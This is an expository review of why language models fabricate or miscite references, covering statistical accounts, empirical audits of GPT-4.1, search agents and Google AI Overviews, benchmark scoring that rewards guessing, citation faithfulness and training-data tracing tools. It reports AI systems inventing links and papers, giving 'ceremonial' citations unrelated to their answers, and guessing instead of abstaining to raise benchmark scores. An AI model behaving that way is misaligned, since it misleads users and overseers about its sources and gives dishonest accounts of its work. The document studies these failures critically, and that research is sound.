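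A language model does not have to invent things, although the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* may suggest otherwise. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated because it no longer imitates the distribution of ordinary text, but that does not matter to a user who wants a reliable reference. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI also argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. A system can also look works up. Kalai and Vempala note that their analysis supports consulting a database of facts while answering, even one built entirely from the training data.

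The theorems help explain why pretraining leaves a model with a tendency to invent references. They would be a poor excuse for a company whose finished product still invents them, because the company can train the product to abstain or connect it to an index.

### A hundred references from GPT-4.1

If rarity is part of the problem, a model should be more accurate when citing works that appear more often in its training data. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 were to real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Niimi could not count how often each paper appeared in the training data, so used its Google Scholar citation count as a stand-in.

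To measure accuracy, Niimi used software to convert each reference and the genuine record into lists of numbers and compare them, with 1 as a perfect match. A reference could score high even with many errors, and one with made-up co-authors, journal, volume and pages scored 0.798. Among 81 references to real papers, the score rose by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in the paper's citation count (the correlation with the logarithm of the count was 0.75).

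Niimi also split all 100 references at the median of 818 citations and scored each one 2 if completely correct, 1 if partly wrong and 0 if invented. The more-cited half averaged 1.245 and the other half 0.725. The 17 invented papers have no citations, so they presumably fell in the less-cited half and lowered its average. If all of them did, the gap between the real papers in the two halves is only about 0.16 points, not 0.52.

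The correlation avoids this problem by leaving out the invented references, so it is evidence only about corruption. The evidence about invention is less direct. Average marks were highest for vision transformers and diffusion models, two areas with very famous papers, and lowest for graph transformers and LoRA, a method for adapting models with little compute.

Niimi reports two thresholds, at about 90 and 1,248 citations. The first is the midpoint of a curve fitted to the scores, where Niimi thinks the model starts to shift from piecing references together to recalling them. The second is the lowest citation count in a cluster of nearly perfect references. Niimi's earlier paper on the same data, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), rounds these to 100 and 1,000, which better reflects the precision possible with a sample of 100 references.

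GPT-4.1 still produced wrong references for papers with citation counts well above the upper threshold. One reference, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", corresponds most closely to a paper with 19,612 citations. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and the model seems to have blended the two with the wording of a survey article. Niimi calls this memory interference. More citations may not prevent it, because they reinforce the model's memory of both papers.

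Niimi then checked seven details in each of the 68 partly wrong references. Titles and first authors were more often correct for papers with more citations, and this improvement began at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong below about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even above that. This makes sense if blogs, lecture notes and the body of other papers usually mention a title or a first author, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that other studies found a similar pattern, with titles the most accurate detail and DOIs the least.

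The year was an exception, with almost no correlation with citations (0.038). Niimi suggests that the model picks a year when the topic was popular. A simpler explanation is that the prompt specified recent papers and its template used 2023 as the example year. Niimi prints four of the faulty references beside the genuine records. GPT-4.1 dated all four 2023, but the real papers are from 2020 to 2022.

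The study tested one model in one field, with a sample small enough to check by hand. The required format also left little room to abstain, because GPT-4.1 could leave a detail blank but could not explain that it had no paper to suggest. Niimi collected the citation counts in October 2025, sixteen months after the model's training data ended, so they overstate how well known the newer papers were then.

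Even so, the results help separate the possible causes. GPT-4.1 often got the details of papers with 90 citations wrong, although such papers have almost certainly appeared more than once in the training data. The broader inequality can account for these errors because it covers references that a model has seen many times and still hasn't learned, whereas the once-seen limit covers only those it has seen once.

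### Does the request cause the invention?

When models were told not to cite anything, none of their 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser therefore describes the invention of references as "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic". But the instruction itself may explain the lack of citations. A better control would be to ask each model to explain, say, seismic design, using a prompt that doesn't mention references.

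Even a fair control with no citations would not show that the request for references is the underlying cause. A model will also rarely give a wrong birthday if nobody asks for one. The request affects how many references a model produces, while the statistical account concerns how many of those are false, so the two explanations are compatible.

Some requests make invented references more likely. In the part of the study that tested memory, Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that had reliable details for only three papers on one of the topics, such as post-tensioned timber connections, would have to ignore one of these instructions. The two models with the lowest error rates, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, gave 3,555 and 3,293 references, while the others each gave between 6,802 and 8,952. Naser suggests that OpenAI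 may have trained these two to cite only when confidence is high.

The request also seems to affect which part of the literature a model has to recall, since Naser's failure rate was 74.1% for recent advances and 55.0% for influential works. Naser does not state which references these rates cover, but the totals fit the earlier explanation that they exclude the prompts with lists of real papers. In total, 29,028 references failed the matching test. If nearly all of these came from memory, at an average failure rate of about 65%, the models gave about 45,000 references from memory and 24,600 from the lists. That split is plausible because each list prompt asked for five papers. The failure rate for answers from memory would then be closer to 65% than to the overall 41.7%, although most of the failures were garbled versions of real papers.

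The gap between recent and influential works supports the statistical account. Kalai and Vempala argue that references usually appear more than once, but they make an exception for very recent papers. Naser also attributes the gap to how much of each kind of work the training data contain.

Naser's repeated runs support the same explanation. References that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real paper 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references that appeared in only one run. A model would produce this pattern if it concentrated its probability on the works it had memorised and spread the rest thinly over a huge number of false ones. The difference may be exaggerated, though, if Naser included the prompts with lists, because the models probably chose many of the same real papers from them every time.

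### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and strengthened or suppressed some of them to see how the answer changed.

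In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that lead to a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates other features, associated with well-known people and things, which suppress the refusal, so the model answers. The name "Michael Batkin", which the model has no information about, doesn't activate these features strongly enough, so the model declines to say what sport he plays. When researchers artificially activated these "known answer" features, the model responded quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

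Anthropic's researchers also asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the model's features for known people, which was apparently enough to prevent a refusal. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

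The paper in this example exists, so the answer is a corrupted reference. But the same mechanism could easily lead to an invented one, because it responds to whether a name is familiar. A model can train on a lot of text about a person or topic without retaining a single complete reference. Niimi's results suggest that this is common, since models learn titles and first authors well before other details. RFM analysis is a standard topic in marketing, so it may have had the same effect as Karpathy's name, though nobody has examined GPT-4.1's internals to check.

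This is a partial explanation of one fairly small model. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. To get an effect, the researchers often had to change features far more than they vary naturally, and activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studies the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models from five families.

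### Tests that reward guessing

Developers can train a model to decline to answer, but models still often guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score even when the guess has only a 1% chance of being right. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain, and will look better on public leaderboards.

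Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows some credit on its ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few specialised tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

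Their proposal is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is q, the expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when q is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. The table gives the expected score for a model deciding whether to give a reference.

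| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | Expected score if 95% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper prints the cost at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Stating the threshold matters because without it a model has no information about how cautious to be. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model tuned for a harsh test will lose points on a lenient one, and developers will argue about which test is fair. If the question includes the threshold, one model could in principle do well at every threshold.

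A list of references is harder to grade than a single fact. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a long answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, though they acknowledge that it would be natural to count degrees of error. If each of eight references is independently 90% likely to be correct, the whole list has only a 43% chance of being counted as correct under the strict rule. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, a model should therefore give a shorter list or none. Grading each reference separately would be more useful to readers, who would rather have three good references than a refusal.

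The argument about incentives is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring and show that it invented less. To respond correctly to a penalty, a model also needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models adjust their answers to a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026) examines that question for open models. As its title suggests, a model may abstain more often without abstaining in the right cases.

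Training can reward abstention directly, so benchmarks do not fully determine how models behave. *I-CALM* (2026) cites several earlier training methods that do this. But a model can decline often and still fail to decline when it should, as the results for Claude Opus 4.8 in the test of 26 models illustrate.

Search does not remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about grading applies equally to models that can search. When a search doesn't settle the question, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards the model for making up an answer.

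## Citing a document the model has retrieved

A model with a search tool can retrieve a page, use it to answer the question, and cite its address, instead of producing a reference from memory. The user can then open the link and check. Some links still lead to pages that never existed, even though the system has a list of real pages to cite. Others lead to real pages that don't support the sentence citing them, or that had no effect on the answer.

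### From a question to a link

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines web search in ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using 171,264 conversations that 613 users donated. The model first decides whether to search. If it does, it turns the user's question into one or more short queries, and a search engine returns a list of pages. The model may use these results to write further queries. The system adds the retrieved text to the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. The model then writes an answer, which may combine this text with what it learned in training, and the system attaches links.

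Products differ greatly in how often they search. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Part of the difference comes from the instructions a company gives its model. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions for GPT-5.3-chat, it ran a search for 478 prompts instead of 634. In the donated conversations, web searches have become more common, but only about 6% of exchanges involved one, so the model had no search result to cite in the rest.

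Some systems add links only after the model has answered, so the links can't show where the answer came from. In others, the model writes the citations itself while reading the retrieved pages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that these citations may reflect what the model used, but that nothing guarantees it. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering with retrieved documents.)

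Wallat and colleagues use a simple example to show that a citation can be good in one respect and bad in another. A user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves two pages. Page A contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and page B praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites one of them.

| Property | How to test it | The Berlin example |
|---|---|---|
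| The cited page exists | Open the link | True of both pages |
| The page supports the claim | Read the page and compare | True of page A only |
| The model relied on the page | Change or remove the page and run the model again | Perhaps true of neither, since the model learned the answer in training |

### Links to pages that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited pages exist, using two collections of web addresses. The first came from answers that other researchers had already collected for DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Rao and colleagues report 53,090 addresses in this collection, but the counts for the ten systems they analyse, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, add up to only 23,269. The larger figure probably includes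 systems that they excluded. The second collection has 168,021 addresses, which three newer models returned for questions from experts in 32 fields.

A program requested each address. If the server returned an error or didn't respond, the link counted as dead, except where the error was one that publishers often use to block automated visitors. The program then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the page had once existed and the link was merely stale. If it had none, Rao and colleagues classed the address as hallucinated. Their results for six of the ten systems show the range:

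| System | Addresses | Dead links | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Deep research agents search and read repeatedly before writing a long report. Together, the two agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems with simpler search. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. The gap therefore reflects one Google product more than deep research in general. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend parts of real addresses into new ones, while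 OpenAI's may link only to pages it has visited. They couldn't check either explanation without access to the systems.

Four of OpenAI's simpler search models together gave roughly 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of those pages. If the pages had once existed, the archive would almost certainly have had some of them. The models seem to have written these addresses from memory, even though they could search.

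The Wayback Machine test can err in both directions. The archive has never covered the whole web, so some real pages that have since disappeared will count as hallucinated. But some websites return an ordinary-looking page for any address, and the archive may have saved one for an address that never led to real content. Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, but the gaps in the archive raise the rates.

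The researchers have good reason to think they missed some invented links. When they opened a sample of 600 ambiguous links in a real browser, 57% led to a paywall or a page blocking automated visitors. They counted these as "not dead" because the website was working. But a publisher's site may well block a visitor before checking whether the article exists, in which case an invented address would look the same as a real one. This matters most for scholarly references, since most of the blocked links were to academic publishers.

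In the larger collection, 8.2% of links were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. Rao and colleagues took these addresses from the search tools' own lists of results, not from the text of the answers, so a dead link is more likely to be an out-of-date entry in a search index than a model's invention. They don't report how many of the dead addresses had never existed. The 3% to 13% range for invented addresses comes entirely from the ten systems in the smaller collection, and newer models have since replaced all ten.

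### Checking the links

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a link checker that a model can use while answering. The checker requests an address, looks it up in the Wayback Machine if the page is missing, and reports whether the link is live, stale, probably invented or impossible to classify. They gave it to three models and asked 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

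These figures cover only links that the checker could confirm as dead. It couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, and the browser test suggests that about one in nine of those is dead too. If so, the true share of dead links after checking is probably about 1% to 3%, depending on the model. The paper's breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented, which is inconsistent with a total of 0.6% unless the breakdown includes addresses that the model proposed and later dropped. The improvement is large even if these higher figures are right.

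How well this works depends on the model, however, because the checker's report is just more text in the model's context. To correct the answer, the model has to replace the flagged address with another page or withdraw the claim. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, used the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 48 invented addresses remained, and 7.5% of the model's links were still dead. Ordinary software could delete flagged links without the model, but the sentence would then have no source. Rao and colleagues would prefer to prevent the problem by letting a system link only to pages it has visited.

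*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 papers. With search switched on, the models received each paper's title and authors and were asked for a complete reference. Of the references they wrote, 50.9% were entirely correct. Ordinary software then fetched the official record of each paper, and the model revised its reference to match. This raised the share of entirely correct references to 78.3% and introduced errors into 0.8% of the details that had been right. When the model had to look up the record and write the reference in a single step, it improved less and the rate of new errors was 4.8%.

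Accuracy in that test was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for older, heavily cited ones. The paper attributes this to models relying on memory even when they can search. Poor search results must also be part of the explanation, because GPT-5's accuracy on artificial intelligence papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, even though its training data ended before either year.

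A link checker also can't detect whether a page is relevant to the claim. If a model replaces a dead link with a live but irrelevant one, the citation will pass the test, but the reader still won't have a source that supports the claim.

### Whether the page supports the claim

Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of four AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a much larger audit, covers the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. It split 7,491 summaries into 98,020 separate claims and used software to compare each claim with the pages cited. The pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims, and another 4.4% could only be inferred from them. For the remaining 11%, the cited pages contradicted the claim, disagreed with one another or didn't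 address it.

With about 13 claims per summary, this means one or two in a typical summary lack proper support. When people rechecked a sample of the software's verdicts, they found only two mistakes, both of which overstated how well a claim was supported. However, the software that split the summaries into claims missed about one fact in six, so those facts went unchecked.

The two audits don't show how much AI search has improved, because one counted whole sentences and the other counted single claims. If each claim has an 89% chance of being supported, a sentence with three independent claims has about a 70% chance of being fully supported.

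Answers about the news have a wider range of sourcing problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters collected the answers in 14 languages in May and June 2025. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. Gemini accounted for much of this, with such problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

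The 31% includes answers with no sources at all, so it is not a rate of miscitation. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it attributed information to a broadcaster or another source in a way the journalists found wrong or impossible to verify, often with phrases such as "according to RTVE". The EBU acknowledges that the wording of the test may have encouraged such attributions, because each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

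The journalists also saw Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produce convincing links to pages that didn't exist. Some appeared to be on the broadcasters' own sites, and Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed stories on controversial subjects. Finland's Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. Asked about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 web addresses but referred to only three of them in its answer.

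In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in the earlier round to 37% in the later one. In a more recent but smaller project, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The project found that the chatbots were still inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

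A page can support a claim and still be a bad source. When asked why Ukraine's president doesn't wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a website that, according to Czech public radio, the Czech army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's summaries on health questions, cites an earlier study of subjects other than health. In that study, the summaries relied more on user-generated content, such as anonymous social media posts, than ordinary search results did.

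### Whether the model relied on the page

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. A citation can fail the last condition if the model answers from memory and then picks a retrieved document that seems to match. They call this post-rationalisation. In the Berlin example, a model that did this would probably cite page A, just as it would if it had used the page, so nobody could detect the problem by reading the answer.

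To look for it, they tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained specifically to cite retrieved documents. They asked it questions answerable from Wikipedia and gave it five passages with each question. From each answer they took a short phrase for which the model had cited a passage, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added that phrase to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. A passage that merely ends with the words "Emperor penguin" is not evidence about penguins, so a model that cites it for that phrase is probably just matching words.

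Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random. The rate was 57% when the passage was relevant to the question but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates cover only the roughly two-thirds of cases in which the model repeated the original phrase in its new answer.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations may be unfaithful. This overstates their result, because 57% is how often the model was misled by a phrase planted in a passage chosen for its relevance. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be much lower. The test also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since a model could take a fact from the right passage and then cite the wrong one. They tested only one model, which is now old. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model's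 citations are not a reliable record of what it used.

A more direct test would be to change the fact in the cited page and see whether the answer changes. If page A gave the capital as Bonn and the model still answered "Berlin", it must have had another basis for the answer. This is much easier than testing the effect of a training document, which requires retraining the model. But the result can be ambiguous, because the model might have relied on the original page A and used its memory only when the altered page conflicted with it. And if several retrieved pages contain the same fact, changing one may have no effect, even though the model relied on them collectively.

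A reader who wants to check one sentence needs a page that supports it, and may not care whether the model used that page. Whether the model relied on the page matters more when nobody checks every citation. A model that answers first and then searches for pages that agree can easily find support for a mistaken answer, and may ignore better pages that contradict it. Reliance also matters to publishers who want credit or payment when a model uses their work.

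### Pages the model read but did not cite

Publishers also lose out when a model uses a page without citing it. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined 13,929 answers from 11 search-enabled models, collected in March and April 2025. For each answer, they subtracted the number of pages cited from the number of pages retrieved, as recorded in the system's search log, and called the difference the attribution gap.

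Perplexity's Sonar models typically retrieved ten pages and cited five, while Google's Gemini models typically retrieved four and cited none. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. After adjusting for the topic and length of the answer, Strauss and colleagues estimate that each family leaves about three pages uncited in a typical answer about current affairs.

The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o models was only 0.18 pages, but Strauss and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI trimmed the logs to show little beyond the pages the answer cited, not because the models were better at giving credit. As evidence, they note that 7% of the pages GPT-4o cited were missing from its log. Either the log was incomplete or the model had cited those pages from memory.

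They describe uncited pages as "exploitation", which assumes that the model used every page in the log, though it may not have. A researcher who opens ten papers and finds three useful will normally cite only those three. Amani and colleagues offer better evidence of uncredited use, because they compared the claims in answers with the retrieved pages. Some claims matched retrieved pages that the answers hadn't cited. The model could have learned some of these facts in training, but it could still have cited the retrieved pages. Claims that matched no retrieved page were often inaccurate.

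### What a log of retrieved documents would prove

Strauss and colleagues propose that every provider keep a standard log of each search, the pages it returned, how relevant the system rated them, and which ones the answer cited. Existing software can record all this. A complete log would show whether the system searched at all, which is useful to know because, in their sample, 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's involved no recorded search, even though search was switched on.

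A complete log would also expose any link the model had written from memory, because the address would be missing from the log. Software could check the answer against the log and remove such links before the user saw them, whether or not the model responded to a warning. Publishers could find out when a system had retrieved their pages without citing them.

Because web pages change, the log would need more than addresses to establish what the model read. Strauss and colleagues suggest identifying each document by a hash, a short code that software computes from data and that changes if the data change. They would usually compute it from the page's address, so it would stay the same if the publisher rewrote the page. A hash of the retrieved text would reveal the change, but recovering the earlier version would require a stored copy, which copyright might make difficult to keep.

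Even with a complete log and saved copies, someone would have to read the page to see whether it supports the claim, and check other evidence to see whether the claim is true. The log would prove that a page was available to the model, but not that the model relied on it. To test that, someone would have to run the same model again with the page altered or removed, and usually only the provider can do so with the exact version and instructions behind the original answer. The provider also writes the log, and the missing GPT-4o citations suggest that outsiders can't assume it is complete. When a model answers without searching, the log contains no documents, so tracing the answer has to start from the training data.

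## Finding an output's words or facts in the training data

When a model answers from memory, the most direct way to look for a source is to search its training data for the words of the answer. This tests whether a document contains the same words or states the same fact, which is one sense in which a claim can "come from" a document. Software can now search all of a large model's training data in a few seconds, but it can rarely identify a single source for a claim.

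### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools prepare an index first. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built theirs around a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given point to the end of a text. The text "to be or not to be" has six suffixes, one starting at each word. In alphabetical order, they are:

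1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

Sorting puts every occurrence of a phrase side by side, like the two occurrences of "to be" at the end of this list, so the software only has to find the first and last entries that begin with the phrase. It can start in the middle of the list and rule out half of what remains at each step, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries. The array stores only the starting position of each suffix, so the whole index, including the text, needs seven bytes per token.

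Infini-gram took about two days to index 1.4 trillion tokens on one machine. It can count any phrase in that collection in under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) compresses the index, which makes much larger collections practical to index.

### From an answer to a list of documents

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses infini-gram to search the complete training data of its OLMo models. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that means 3.2 billion documents. The user sees the model's answer with some phrases highlighted, next to documents that contain them. Liu and colleagues describe five steps:

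1. Find every phrase in the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. A phrase can't run past the end of a sentence or line, and the software ignores it if it is part of a longer match.
2. Keep the most distinctive phrases, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. The software multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each phrase and keeps the phrases with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words.
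3. Fetch up to ten passages for each phrase, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping phrases into one highlight, and combine passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by the words they share with the question and answer.

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which need the most computation, on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. These steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on one cloud server with 40 terabytes of storage.

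They tested the ranking by having GPT-4o rate each document's relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (exactly the right topic). The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. If a rating of 2 or 3 counts as relevant, 63.3% of the top documents were relevant, and 55.1% of the top five. This means that more than a third of the time, the first document is at best loosely related to the question. A human expert had given similar ratings to an earlier version. The ratings cover only the topic, so a document could score 3 without supporting the answer.

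Short matches mean very little, because new human writing also contains many of them. In the infini-gram study, Liu and colleagues examined human-written documents that were not in the indexed text. For each token, they measured the longest run of tokens immediately before it that also appeared in the index. The median was six tokens, even though the index held only 360 billion tokens, less than a tenth of OLMo's training data.

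### A fact that thousands of pages repeat

In one of the OLMoTrace examples, the model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found those words in the training data. It retrieved ten documents, the most it will fetch for one phrase, so the data may contain many more. Other pages will give the same fact in different words. Common phrases can recur tens of thousands of times. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reports 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist" in 1.4 trillion tokens of web text.

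The model could have learned a fact like this from any of the matching pages, and probably learned it from many. When more than ten pages match, OLMoTrace picks ten at random, so a page's inclusion isn't evidence that it mattered more than the pages left out. Requiring a longer match might narrow the results to one page, but sharing more of the answer's wording doesn't make that page more likely to be where the model learned the date.

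A match may not be the original source of the words either. OLMo also wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the line "I'm going on an adventure", which OLMoTrace found in hobbit fan fiction. The line is from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction had probably borrowed it too.

The matches can still help someone check the fact. OLMoTrace can usually give the web address of a document from the pretraining data, so the user can read the passage in context and judge the site. But the number of matches is a poor guide to truth, because people also copy popular errors thousands of times.

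### Fragments of an invented paper

Nobody outside OpenAI can run this search for the invented RFM paper, because GPT-4.1's training data are not public. But Niimi's comparison with real articles suggests what the search would find. The full title would probably match nothing, but "RFM and CLV: Using" would match citations of the article by Fader, Hardie and Lee. The journal's name would match the real journal, and the surnames would match Chitturi, Raghunathan and probably other people. "12(1), 1–10" would match the opening articles of many journals.

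OLMoTrace would not present these results clearly. It ends a match at a full stop, and references contain many full stops, so even a correct reference would probably come back in pieces. It also merges overlapping matches, which could cause a worse problem. If one document contains "RFM and CLV: Using" and an unrelated one contains "Using Customer Data for", OLMoTrace could highlight "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for" as one match, although no document contains the whole phrase. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out this flaw and describes a similar tool, SimpleTrace, that merges phrases only if the combined phrase also occurs in the data.

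A better test is to search the training data for the whole title as one phrase. If there are no results, the reader has good reason to suspect that the reference is invented, although no training data include every real paper. Exact search will also miss a title that is punctuated differently in the data or hyphenated at a line break. A match doesn't prove that the paper exists, since some published papers contain invented references, and later models may train on those papers.

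We can't tell from the fragments how the reference came about. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of survey papers about AI, found similar "chimeric" references, which combined real research with plausible authors, titles, venues and identifiers that did not belong together. A language model could have produced them, but faulty reference software or an author working from memory could have made some of the same errors. In the RFM case we know a model wrote the reference, but matching its fragments to the training data would show only which records resemble it. An unmatched title is a useful warning that the paper may not exist, but it gives the reader no source to follow.

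### The same fact in different words

Exact search works poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after changing the names of variables and other elements. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked.

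SoftMatcha 2 can find text that differs slightly from the search phrase because it uses similar words or adds or skips words. Even so, 95% of searches through 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 0.3 seconds. Yoneda and colleagues used it to look for AI benchmark questions in web text that developers might use for training. Exact search had flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. SoftMatcha 2 flagged another 36, and the researchers confirmed 29 of them by hand.

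But a passage with similar words can state a different fact. When Yoneda and colleagues searched for "olympics gold medalist", the phrase "olympics silver medalist" got a higher similarity score (84.8%) than "olympic gold medallist" (82.0%). Eleven of the 29 confirmed questions were the same problem with different numbers. Such matches help find leaked test questions, but a factual claim often depends on the number. The tool also can't match rewordings that span several words, such as "U.S." and "United States".

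If the model worked out the answer, the training data may contain no matching text. For example, a model asked how old the Space Needle was in 2000 could subtract 1962 and answer 38 without having read that figure. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B and found little matching text. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in its final decision. The decision is probably a short part of the answer, which would explain some of the difference, but it is the part people would most want to trace.

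### Training a model to name its documents

Developers could instead train a model to name the documents it learned from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) inserted an identifier into the text of each training document. They generated 100,000 documents about fictional people and put each fact in only one, so that every question had one correct source. The identifiers combined the first three letters of people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

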